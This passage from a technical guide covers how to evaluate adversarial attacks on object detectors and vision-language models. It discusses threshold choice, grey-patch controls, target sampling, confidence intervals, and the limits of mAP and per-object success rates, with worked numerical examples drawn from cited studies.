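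An attacker can also tune an attack to a particular confidence threshold. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that can keep altering an image until the detector reports no boxes. In one example, YOLOv8 reported no boxes at a threshold of 0.50 after 90 rounds, but at 0.25 it still reported inaccurate boxes on the same image. Because the attack stops once it fully succeeds at 0.50, its success reveals little about how far below 0.50 the confidences fell. The paper also reports that attacks on detectors with lower thresholds needed more distortion. A comparison of thresholds should therefore either rerun such an attack for each threshold or state which one it was tuned to.

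### Choosing the operating point and freezing it

If a study concerns a particular deployed product, its operating point is already known and the evaluator should use it. Otherwise, the evaluator has to choose one without letting the attack influence the choice. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the IoU threshold, the treatment of class and the one-to-one matching before looking at any attacked images.
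2. Choose each detector's confidence threshold on clean validation images, by a stated criterion, and keep those images out of the test.
3. Apply the same thresholds to every test condition, with and without the attack.
4. Save all boxes down to a very low confidence, so that anyone can recalculate the results at other thresholds.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) follows the central steps in a test without an attacker. It measures how well three detectors find people in search-and-rescue drone photographs under simulated smoke, rain, darkness and other conditions. For each detector and dataset, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold with the best F1 score on clean validation images, then used it unchanged for the clean test and all 27 degraded versions. They reason that a search team commits to one threshold before a flight and cannot look up the best one for the weather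 it meets.

The chosen thresholds varied widely between detectors. On HERIDAL, a dataset of wilderness photographs taken from high altitude, they were 0.45 for YOLO11, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.99 for Faster R-CNN. On SARD, which shows staged rescue scenes, they were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.96. A shared threshold of 0.5 would have been far below Faster R-CNN's best setting on both datasets.

The criterion matters too. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, which suits few safety applications. Dumitriu and colleagues also choose thresholds on validation data and freeze them, but they use the F2 score, which gives recall more weight because missing a rip current costs more than a false alarm:

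F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In the street photograph from the first section, a confidence threshold of 0.30 gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increases precision to 1.00 and lowers recall to 0.50. F1 is 0.67 at both thresholds, but F2 is higher at 0.30 (0.71, compared with 0.56) because it gives more weight to finding objects. A threshold of 0.70 would do better than either on this photograph. An evaluator could instead limit false alarms per image and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

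A defence often changes the detector, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani gave Faster R-CNN extra training on darkened images, its best threshold on clean SARD images fell from 0.96 to 0.65. They applied the same selection rule to the retrained detector and kept the new value fixed. This is fair because anyone deploying the new detector would also reset its threshold, and the choice still relies only on clean images. Repeating the training can also move the threshold slightly. Three training runs of YOLO11 gave thresholds of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30.

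A frozen confidence threshold can make a detector look worse than it is if the threshold is badly placed, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mAP50 beside recall. In the darkest images, recall was zero for all three detectors and mAP50 never exceeded 0.010. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because there were almost no correct boxes to recover. In moderate rain on HERIDAL, by contrast, RT-DETR found only 21.7% of people at its frozen threshold, but its mAP50 was 0.497. With a single class, mAP50 cannot be much higher than the highest recall at any threshold, so about half the people or more still had a matching box at some confidence. A lower threshold would have found many more of them, but with more false alarms.

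The same check works for attacks. If recall and AP both fall sharply, the attack has removed the boxes, moved them off the objects, or left them ranked below many false ones. If recall falls sharply but AP changes little, most of the boxes are still there with lower confidences.

### How retuning after the attack misleads

Suppose a test set contains ten people. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, chosen on clean data, the detector finds nine of them and raises one false alarm. An attack lowers the confidence of all nine detections to between 0.20 and 0.30. At the same threshold, the detector now finds nobody, so the attack's success rate is 100%.

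If the evaluator picks the confidence threshold with the best F1 score on the attacked images, the threshold might drop to 0.20. The detector then finds all nine people again, with perhaps 12 false alarms, and the attack appears to have failed completely. But in deployment, nobody would know about the attack in time to lower the threshold. Retuning also favours detectors that produce few false boxes at low confidences. Lowering the threshold can recover their detections without adding many false alarms, so they look robust even if they would have missed every pedestrian at their real settings.

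Retuning can also exaggerate an attack. Suppose a different attack doesn't change the nine people's confidences, six of which are above 0.70 and three between 0.50 and 0.60, but adds 20 false boxes at 0.65. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector still finds all nine people, with 21 false alarms, and its F1 score is 0.45. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes the false boxes and increases F1 to 0.75, but also removes the three people with lower confidences. After retuning, the attack appears to have hidden a third of the nine people, although it hid none.

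Using different thresholds before and after the attack causes similar errors. Li and Shafto avoid this by requiring an IoU and a confidence of at least 0.3 both when they select targets and when they check the attacked image. If they had selected targets at a confidence of 0.3 and checked them at 0.5, a car that scored 0.40 in both images would have counted as a success for an attack that did nothing to it. Selecting at 0.5 and checking at 0.3 would hide real successes, because a car that fell from 0.90 to 0.40 would still count as found.

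### A grid of thresholds

Readers can't tell how much a result depends on the thresholds if it is reported for only one pair. Suppose that before the attack a detector found five people, each with a confidence and an IoU above 0.9, so that all five are eligible under any rule considered here. After the attack, no person's box overlaps anyone else, and the detector's best box on each person is as follows.

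| Person | Confidence | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| first | no box | – |
| second | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| third | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| fourth | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| fifth | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The success rate of the attack then depends on both thresholds.

| Overlap required | Confidence 0.10 | Confidence 0.25 | Confidence 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| IoU of at least 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 100% |

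With different thresholds, two papers could use the same detector output for five people and report that the attack hid one of them or all five. The grid also shows how the attack works. Success rises from left to right when the attack lowers confidences, and from top to bottom when it leaves boxes badly placed. An attack that removed every box would score 100% in all nine cells.

A grid takes almost no extra computation, since the evaluator can fill it from saved low-confidence boxes without rerunning the detector. Because it gives researchers nine results to choose from, they should name the main cell before the test and put the operating point there. The other confidence columns should be close enough to the operating point to be plausible settings for the same detector. For Faster R-CNN in AegisBench, that would mean values around 0.96 or 0.99. The paper should also report the number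 of false alarms per image on clean data for each column, so that readers can tell whether anyone would run the detector at the threshold where it looks most robust.

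## Choosing target objects, controls and sample size

Some objects are much easier to hide than others, so an attack's success rate depends on which objects the evaluator targets. Li and Shafto's 2024 study is a good example of how to design such a test. Its five detectors are now old, but its results show how strongly the choice of targets can affect the success rate.

### One random target per image

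Li and Shafto tested vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks on YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. They treated each COCO photograph as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and keep the objects it finds with the right class, an IoU of at least 0.3 and a confidence of at least 0.3.
2. Draw one of these objects at random as the target, and another that does not overlap it as the object to alter.
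3. Alter the pixels of the second object over 10, 50, 100 or 200 rounds of optimisation.
4. Run the detector again and check the target with the same thresholds.

They resampled 4,000 images for every combination of detector, attack and number of rounds. According to their appendix, they used the same images and object pairs each time to make the comparisons more accurate.

Drawing the target at random keeps researchers from choosing easy cases, deliberately or not. But an image needs at least two suitable objects, so the results provide little evidence about a stop sign alone on an empty road. Each image also supplies only one target, so an object in a crowded scene is less likely to be drawn than one in a sparse scene.

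After 200 rounds, the odds of a successful vanishing attack (successes divided by failures) were about ten times as high against YOLOv3 as against Faster R-CNN. Under the untargeted attack, the two detectors did not differ significantly.

In all 15 combinations of detector and attack, attacks succeeded more often on targets with low confidence on the clean image. This is unsurprising because a target at 0.35 has to lose only 0.05 to drop below the threshold of 0.3, while one at 0.95 has to lose 0.65. The table gives the factor by which the odds of success rise when the target's clean confidence is 0.5 lower, converted from Li and Shafto's regression results.

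| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| SSD | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| RetinaNet | 4.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Multiplying the odds of success by 1.5 would raise a success rate of 50% to 60%, and multiplying them by 4.6 would raise a rate of 10% to about 34%.

Li and Shafto then deliberately chose easier cases. They selected targets with a confidence below 0.5 and altered objects that filled more than a quarter of the image and were less than a quarter of the image away from the target. Under these conditions, the vanishing attack succeeded on more than 90% of targets against YOLOv3 and more than 70% against SSD. These figures reflect all three conditions, so they cannot be attributed to low confidence alone.

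### How the mix of targets changes the rate

Suppose two detectors are equally vulnerable. An attack makes each of them lose 50% of its low-confidence targets and 10% of its high-confidence ones. Low-confidence targets make up 20% of the first detector's eligible objects and 60% of the second's. The overall success rates are then:

first detector: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

second detector: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

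The second detector looks almost twice as vulnerable, although the attack works equally well on both within each group.

The mix of targets can even reverse a ranking. If the first detector instead lost 60% of its low-confidence targets and 15% of its high-confidence ones, it would be worse than the second in both groups, but its overall rate would be 24%, well below the second's 34%.

Besides confidence, camera position can also cause such differences. *AdvScene* (2026) describes a test with printed patches on seven objects, including three traffic signs, photographed from many positions. The test attacked an image classifier, but the same problem arises with detectors. At angles of less than 15 degrees, the patches succeeded in 62.6% of photographs taken from within a metre and 24.7% of those taken from beyond three metres. At more than 45 degrees, they succeeded in only 0.2% of photographs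 taken from within a metre. The overall success rate was 45.3%, but the same patches could have scored 20% or 60% with a different set of camera positions.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to compare detectors only on objects that all of them find on the clean image. This shared list shrinks as detectors are added. If five detectors each found 80% of objects, and their misses were independent, only 33% of objects would make the list. Real detectors tend to miss the same difficult objects, so the loss is usually smaller. But the remaining objects are mostly easy ones, and attack success rates on them may be lower than in ordinary use, so each detector's rate on its own eligible objects is worth reporting too.

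A second remedy is to divide the targets into groups, such as small, medium and large objects, and report a rate for each. The evaluator can combine these rates into a single figure by using the same group weights for every detector. In the example of the two equally vulnerable detectors, giving low-confidence targets a weight of 40% produces a rate of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% for both detectors.

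Strata based on confidence work well for comparing attacks on one detector but less well across detectors, whose confidences are not directly comparable. Object size, distance and visible fraction mean the same thing for every detector.

Regression can handle several such properties at once, when dividing the targets by all of them would leave too few in each group. Li and Shafto used logistic regression, which in a simple form fits an equation like this one:

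log(odds of success) = a + b × confidence + c × size + d × distance

Each coefficient estimates the effect of one property with the others held constant, which can change a conclusion. In Li and Shafto's plots, attacks seemed to succeed less often on classes that detectors generally find easily. Once they controlled for the detector's confidence in the target object, this pattern largely disappeared. High class accuracy was associated with less success in five of the 15 combinations and more success in four, with no clear effect in the other six.

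Regression adjusts only for variables the researchers measured. Li and Shafto did not control the targets' confidence, and an object may have low confidence because it is small, blurred or half hidden, any of which could also make it easier to attack. Their evidence about the altered region was firmer because, in another experiment, they set its size and distance from the target. Larger and closer regions made attacks more successful against every detector.

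### Controls for a patch that covers the object

A patch can hide a person from the detector just by covering part of the body, so the evaluator needs a control patch of the same size and in the same place, but without the adversarial pattern.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., October 2026) pairs each adversarial patch with a plain grey one. For each of the eleven models, both patches are squares centred on the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. On a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 8% of the box.

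Liang and colleagues count an attack only if the model still finds the person under the grey patch. Their conditional attack success rate (cASR) is:

cASR = people found under the grey patch but not under the adversarial patch / people found under the grey patch

Other ways of using the same control give different figures. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 people without a patch, 70 with the grey patch and 30 with the adversarial patch. Suppose also that all 30 are among the 70, and all 70 are among the 90.

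| Measure | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| against the clean baseline | (90 − 30) / 90 | 67% |
| after subtracting the grey effect | (90 − 30) / 90 − (90 − 70) / 90 | 44% |
| among those found under grey | (70 − 30) / 70 | 57% |

The 67% is the whole effect of wearing the patch, including covering the body. It suits questions about practical risk, because a real patch always covers something. The 44% is the share of people found without a patch whom the detector misses only because of the patch's pattern. The 57% counts the same people as a share of those whom a plain patch would not have hidden.

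The last two figures differ in how they treat the 20 people the detector missed under the grey patch. Nobody can tell whether the pattern would have hidden them if covering the body had not already done so. Subtraction keeps them in the denominator, as if the pattern had failed on them. Liang and colleagues argue that this underestimates the adversarial effect when the grey patch itself causes many failures. The conditional rate leaves them out and so describes only the remaining 70, who may be easier or harder to hide than the 20 left out.

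Insecticide researchers face a similar problem, because some mosquitoes die without any poison. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation* corrects for this with Abbott's formula, where T is the percentage that died on the poisoned bait and C the percentage that died on the control:

corrected mortality = (T − C) / (100 − C) × 100

With 67% for the adversarial patch and 22% for the grey one, the correction gives 57%, the same as the conditional rate. The mosquito researchers applied the correction only when control mortality was between 5% and 20%, and repeated any test where it was higher. By that standard, a grey patch that hides 22% of people disrupts detection too much, and the evaluator should try a smaller patch.

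The conditional rate agrees with Abbott's formula only if everyone found under the adversarial patch was also found under the grey one. Suppose the totals stay at 90, 70 and 30, but ten of the 30 people found under the adversarial patch were missed under the grey one. Then only 20 of the 70 people found under the grey patch are still found under the adversarial one, and the conditional rate is 50/70, or 71%. Subtraction still gives 44% and Abbott's formula still gives 57%, because both use only the totals. The evaluator therefore has to save the result for each person to calculate the conditional rate.

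A model sometimes finds people under the grey patch whom it missed without a patch. On 999 street photographs from Waymo, a self-driving car company, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B found about 276 people without a patch and 305 with the grey one, so at least 29 must have been found only under the grey patch. These people were included in the conditional rate, although the usual rule would have excluded them because they were not detected without a patch. Requiring the model to find each person both without a patch and under the grey one would exclude them.

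### Other controls

Random noise, like plain grey, can serve as a control. It has strong contrasts and fine detail, as most adversarial patches do, so it also tests whether any busy texture would work. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), noise patches succeeded on 7.1% to 10.5% of ships across three versions of YOLOv5, compared with 49.3% to 58.0% for optimised patches. Covering the ships or adding texture to them therefore explains only a small part of the result. In a physical test with patches shown on a screen, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a blank black screen and a screen of random noise as controls.

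Putting the patch beside the object avoids covering it, but this is a different attack and does not show how much of the effect of a patch on the object comes from its pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, placed patches on car roofs and around cars. The patches around the cars worked best in digital tests, while those on the roofs worked best when printed and photographed from above.

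Physical tests also need footage without any patch, taken under the same conditions. A detector may find a car near the confidence threshold in one take and miss it in the next because the light changed slightly. If the evaluator selects 100 cars found in the first take and the detector misses five of them in a second take without patches, the test would record a 5% success rate with no attack. *AdvScene* corrects for such failures by subtracting the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one, at the same viewing angles and distances. This difference, called attack gain, does not separate the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the object, because the comparison images contain no grey patch.

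When an attack alters a neighbouring object, as Li and Shafto's did, a suitable control would replace that object with grey or random pixels. Detectors use context, so they may miss a bottle partly because the sandwich beside it is no longer recognisable.

### Results with the grey-patch control

Liang and colleagues trained a separate digital patch for each of their eleven models, with full knowledge of the model, on 1,324 photographs. They tested the patches on 331 other photographs from the same three datasets and on the 999 Waymo images, which none of the patches had been trained on. The table gives the conditional success rates, in per cent, and the share of people each model found on clean Waymo images.

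| Model | Type | 331 photographs | Waymo | Found clean, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | ordinary detector | 78.3 | 86.1 | 74.5 |
| YOLO26s | ordinary detector | 65.3 | 38.7 | 75.5 |
| RT-DETRv2 | ordinary detector | 61.9 | 80.4 | 65.8 |
| GDINO-Tiny | open-vocabulary detector | 63.6 | 62.1 | 89.8 |
| GDINO-Base | open-vocabulary detector | 54.9 | 40.2 | 90.7 |
| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary detector | 18.2 | 25.3 | 75.2 |
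| InternVL3-2B | vision-language model | 57.7 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language model | 55.2 | 15.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language model | 20.1 | 39.7 | 90.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language model | 14.3 | 5.8 | 87.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language model | 9.2 | 9.6 | 51.1 |

These rates count both missing boxes and boxes in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors, and that replacing one with the other does not necessarily make a system safer. The figures support this, since attacks on InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B succeeded more often on the 331 photographs than attacks on two of the six detectors, and success rates differed more within each family than between the two.

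The exact ranking is less certain because the rates change with the wording of the request. MiniCPM-V 4.6 has the lowest rate on the 331 photographs, but when Liang and colleagues kept its patch and changed the wording of the request to find the person, the rate rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. For InternVL3-2B, rewording lowered the rate from 57.7% to as little as 28.0%.

The grey-patch rule also brings back the problem of the target mix, because each model is scored only on the people it still detects under the grey patch. On Waymo, MiniCPM-V 4.6 detected about 510 people without a patch and 366 under the grey one. Its 9.6% figure therefore covers little more than a third of the pedestrians, probably the clearest ones. Qwen3-VL-2B detected 90.3% of the pedestrians without a patch, so its 39.7% figure may well include many harder cases. Comparing the two models on people both detected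 under the grey patch would show how much of the gap remains.

### How many targets are enough

Even with a good choice of targets, a success rate from a sample is only an estimate. If the targets are independent, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n of them is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate. If researchers repeated the study many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Miller (2024) recommends this calculation for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and it applies equally to counts of lost objects. For a success rate of 60%, the calculation gives the following margins.

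| Independent targets | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 |
| 200 | ±6.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many targets. Li and Shafto could therefore detect differences of a few percentage points with 4,000 images per combination, but only large differences with the 200 images they used for each deliberate selection.

The ±1.5 margin for the 4,000 images is slightly too narrow. Li and Shafto drew them in 20 batches of 200 from COCO's 5,000 images, and the same image could appear in several batches. If every image was eligible, the draws contained only about 2,800 different images. If a repeated image also gave the same outcome each time, the margin would be about ±2.0.

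The sample size is the number of eligible targets. For MiniCPM-V 4.6 on Waymo, it is 366, not 999, which widens the margin of error around 9.6% from ±1.8 to ±3.0 percentage points.

The formula fails when a success rate is close to 0% or 100%. One of Liang and colleagues' datasets supplied only 41 of the 331 test photographs, and the attack on YOLO11s succeeded on all the eligible images from it. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%, runs from about 91% to 100% for 41 successes out of 41. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for precision and recall at a fixed confidence threshold.

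### Objects that stand or fall together

Both calculations assume that the targets are independent, which objects in the same image rarely are. If an image contains m targets and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is r, the variance of the success rate grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose a study attacks the detection of 1,000 people in 200 images, five in each, and succeeds on 60% of them. If the outcomes are independent, the 95% margin of error is ±3.0 percentage points. If outcomes within an image have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large and the margin is ±5.3 points. If all five people in an image have the same outcome, the variance is five times as large and the margin is ±6.8 points, the same as for 200 independent people.

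Miller shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how large this effect can be. In a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times larger after accounting for correlation between questions about the same passage. Miller's clustered standard error estimates that correlation from the data, so the evaluator does not have to guess it. Drawing one target per image, as Li and Shafto did, avoids most of the problem.

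Video is a more extreme case, as with Du and colleagues' car-park footage. One video in RipBench, the rip-current dataset of Dumitriu and colleagues, has 150 annotated frames. RT-DETR-l did not locate the rip current correctly in any of them, while RF-DETR detectors reached F2 scores of 0.63 to 0.82. Counting the frames as 150 independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence, because they all show the same difficult scene. *AdvScene*'s physical test has the same weakness, since it used about 305 photographs of each object but only seven objects.

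All the images in a patch study may also share one patch. The confidence interval then shows how the result might vary with other images, but researchers would need to train several patches from different random starts to see how much it varies between training runs. Liang and colleagues' results are for one patch per model.

### Comparing attacks on the same targets

When two attacks use the same targets, the evaluator should compare them target by target. Suppose attack A hides 120 of 200 people (60%) and attack B hides 104 (52%). Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 8 points with a margin of ±9.7, so the attacks might be equally strong. Comparing the two outcomes for each person can show whether one attack is stronger.

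| | B hides the person | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A hides the person | 100 | 20 |
| A fails | 4 | 76 |

The 176 people on whom the attacks agree give no reason to prefer either. Of the other 24, A hides 20 and B hides four. If the attacks were equally strong, such a lopsided split would be about as likely as getting at least 20 heads or at least 20 tails in 24 tosses of a coin, or about 0.15%. The difference in the success rates can also be given with a paired margin:

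SE of the difference = √(((20 + 4) / 200 − 0.08²) / 200) = 0.024

The difference is therefore 8 points with a margin of ±4.7, about half as wide as before. Pairing narrows the margin because the same people tend to be easy or hard to hide with either attack, and it would not if the two attacks' successes were unrelated.

The same method works for two detectors under one attack, provided both found the targets before it. If each image contains several targets, the calculation also has to allow for clustering.

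Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and at the usual 5% level two or three pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally robust. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to more than two models by analysing all the models together. A simpler precaution is to choose the few comparisons that matter before running the test.

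### Confidence intervals for mAP

No such formula works for mAP, because it is calculated from rankings that pool boxes from all the images and is not an average of separate scores for objects or images. The apple study therefore gives Wilson intervals for precision and recall but not for mAP.

The usual solution is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets by resampling the one at hand:

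1. From the n test images, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Carry along all the annotations and reported boxes of each drawn image, and calculate mAP from scratch.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and take the values at 2.5% and 97.5% as the ends of the interval.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) calls this a percentile bootstrap interval. In object detection, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used the method to put 99.9% intervals around the scores of leading entries.

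Whole images have to be drawn because drawing individual boxes or cars would break the link between a false box and the scene that produced it. In the example with four cars in three images, suppose the car without a box is in image B. AP50, calculated as the exact area under the adjusted curve, is 0.625 for the original set. It is 0.72 if the draw is A, A and B, but only 0.11 if the draw is B, B and C, because the false box in B then appears twice and outranks the one correct box.

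To compare two attacks by mAP, the evaluator should score both on each set of drawn images and record the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant. *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2013) explains that separate intervals for the two methods can overlap even when one beats the other on every draw, because some draws contain harder images than others.

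*SPARC* (2026), a study of systems that match images with text, uses the same approach with 5,000 draws. Each drawn image keeps all its captions, image regions and altered versions, and the study recalculates every statistic from scratch for each draw. An attack study can do the same for conditional success rates, recalculating both the numerator and the denominator because the number of people detected under the grey patch changes from draw to draw.

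Bootstrapping COCO mAP raises two practical problems. COCOeval discards repeated image IDs, so each copy of an image needs its own ID to be counted separately. Rare classes can also be missing from a resample. If only one image in a test set of 200 contains a stop sign, about 37% of resamples will omit it, and COCOeval will then average over one fewer class. The bootstrap interval therefore partly reflects changes in the set of classes. Restricting the analysis to classes that appear in many images, chosen before the test, largely avoids this second problem.

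## What per-object success rates leave out

A success rate for chosen targets measures only what happens to those targets. It leaves out false boxes elsewhere in the image, other objects that the detector no longer finds, duplicate boxes, and boxes that fit worse than before but still pass the overlap threshold. It also describes only one operating point. mAP accounts for all of this to some extent, which is the best argument for reporting it in attack studies.

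### Equal success, unequal damage

Suppose ten photographs each contain two cars, and an attacker wants to hide one chosen car in each. Without an attack, the detector finds all 20 cars with confidences between 0.80 and 0.95 and reports no false boxes, so AP50 for cars is 1.

A per-object success rate doesn't count the false boxes that an attack adds. Two attacks remove the boxes of the same five targets, so both have a success rate of 50%. The first changes nothing else, but the second also makes the detector report three false "car" boxes in every photograph, each with a confidence of 0.99.

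After the first attack, 15 correct boxes remain and AP50 is 15/20, or 0.75. After the second, 30 false boxes rank above all 15 correct boxes in the pooled ranking. Precision is 1/31 at the first correct box and rises to 15/45 at the last, so the adjusted precision is 1/3 at all 15 correct boxes. AP50 is therefore (15 × 1/3) / 20, or 0.25.

The table adds two more attacks with the same success rate. The operating point is 0.50.

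| Attack | Targets lost | Other cars lost | False boxes per image | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| hides five targets | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| hides five targets and five other cars | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| hides five targets, adds 30 false boxes at 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0.25 |
| hides five targets, adds 30 false boxes at 0.60 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0.75 |

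AP separates the first three attacks but not the last, whose false boxes all rank below the correct ones. The detector still reports these boxes at its operating point, and a car might brake for them, but they do not change AP50. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates this weakness with two detectors that have the same AP although one reports an extra false box, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists it among the pitfalls of AP. A stable AP therefore does not rule out fabricated boxes, although a fall in AP can reveal them.

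Duplicate boxes can leave mAP unchanged in the same way. *Probabilistic Object Detection* describes a test on COCO images in which each object's first box had a confidence of 100% and all its duplicates had 90%. The output still received a perfect mAP. Confidences vary much more in practice, so a duplicate at 85% on a nearby car can outrank the only correct box on a distant car, which lowers AP.

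### Boxes that shrink

An attack can also change a box without removing it. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a detector draw boxes that are too small, to disrupt collision avoidance in driver-assistance systems. Suppose a car's box shrinks from 100 pixels high to 72 and keeps its width. Its IoU with the original box is 0.72, so a success rate with a threshold of 0.5 does not count the car as lost. But a system that estimates distance from box height would place a car 20 metres away at about 28 metres.

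COCO mAP would partly reflect this change, because the box matches at only five of the ten IoU thresholds. *ShrinkBox* nevertheless rejects mAP, arguing that the attack does not alter it. The score stays the same only because the comparison uses annotations that the attacker has also shrunk. A large enough change in the boxes would lower the score against the original annotations.

*ShrinkBox* defines its own success rate instead. It first matches each reported box to the shrunken annotation at an IoU of 0.6, then counts a success if:

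reported height < shrunken height + (original height − shrunken height) × (1 − X)

Here X sets how close the reported height must be to the shrunken height. With X at 0.9, the car's box would have to be less than 72 + 28 × 0.1 = 74.8 pixels high. This rule measures the intended effect directly, whereas a fall in mAP would not show whether the boxes had become smaller, larger or displaced. But the rate covers only matched boxes, so it should be reported with a count of missed objects.

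### One operating point or many

The success rate at a fixed confidence threshold does not show how far below the threshold an attack pushes an object's confidence. Suppose one attack lowers the confidences of ten cars to 0.24, and another lowers them to 0.01. At a threshold of 0.25, both attacks have a success rate of 100%. If the rest of the dataset contains ten false "car" boxes with confidences between 0.05 and 0.20, AP50 is 1 after the first attack and 0.5 after the second. An engineer could undo the first attack by lowering the threshold slightly, but undoing the second would mean accepting all ten false boxes too.

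*Metrics reloaded* (2022) objects to judging a detector at a single confidence threshold, because that threshold may be a poor one. Its recommendations come from 73 experts and mostly concern biomedical images. It recommends pairing a measure at a fixed threshold, such as the F1 score, with one that covers many thresholds. For the measure that covers many thresholds, it suggests either AP, which is more standardised, or the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC), which is easier to interpret. A FROC curve plots the share of objects found against the number of false boxes per image as the threshold changes.

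The recommendation concerns ordinary performance, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on a detector that many people will deploy with different settings. The reasoning is weaker for a finished product with a fixed threshold, which would miss the ten cars at 0.24 despite an AP of 1.

### What a flood of false boxes can do

False boxes can do harm even when the detector still finds every real object. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), covers attacks that slow a system by giving it too much to process.

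 Some of these attacks create huge numbers of candidate boxes, which non-maximum suppression then has to sort and compare.

*Phantom Sponges* (2022), an early example, shows that an attacker must trade off adding candidates against preserving the original objects. One setting sent 19,200 candidates to non-maximum suppression but preserved only 18% of the original objects. A second setting added 13,800 candidates and preserved 56%. The second setting looks much weaker if success is measured by the share of objects that vanish, although it still created most of the extra work.

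The boxes that remain can also overload the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame, because every unmatched box may start a new track. Gu and colleagues report a test in which an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7. Tracking time per frame rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, while a camera that takes 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame.

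Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. In an independent evaluation described in the survey, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on non-maximum suppression and found that they did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. With the usual limit of 300 boxes per image, the attacked detectors returned between 152 and 300 boxes, compared with six without an attack. With a limit of ten, they returned six to eight.

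Once an attack fills all 300 places in the detector's output, the number of false boxes cannot rise further, so two attacks of very different strength may get the same score. An evaluator should state this limit and how often the output reached it. Neither mAP nor a count of reported boxes measures delay, since non-maximum suppression may spend a long time on candidates that it then discards. To support a claim about delay, an evaluator needs to time the detector on the intended hardware.

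### A detector that kept its boxes but lost its accuracy

Counting boxes can mislead in the opposite direction when an attack leaves the number fairly stable but makes most of the boxes wrong. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports such a case in a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

The tests covered four spiking detectors and the conventional detectors they derive from, using the first 1,000 images of COCO's validation set. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that changes the pixels in small steps and keeps each change within a fixed limit. Its objective was to reduce the sum of the detector's confidences, so the expected result was an empty output. The main test used ten steps and gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector.

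The attack on the spiking detector EMS-YOLO reduced AP50 averaged over classes from 0.528 to 0.042, but reduced the number of reported boxes by only 29%. The same attack removed 99.6% of the boxes reported by YOLOv3-tiny, EMS-YOLO's conventional counterpart. In one example image, EMS-YOLO reported five correct boxes before the attack and five boxes in places with no object afterwards.

Kang and Baek propose a Quality Corruption Index (QCI) to measure this gap:

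QCI = relative fall in AP50 (%) − relative fall in the number of boxes (%)

For EMS-YOLO, the index is 92 − 29 = 63. A value near zero means that accuracy and the number of boxes fell by similar amounts. The table shows how the index varied with the limit on pixel changes, given as a fraction of the full range of pixel values.
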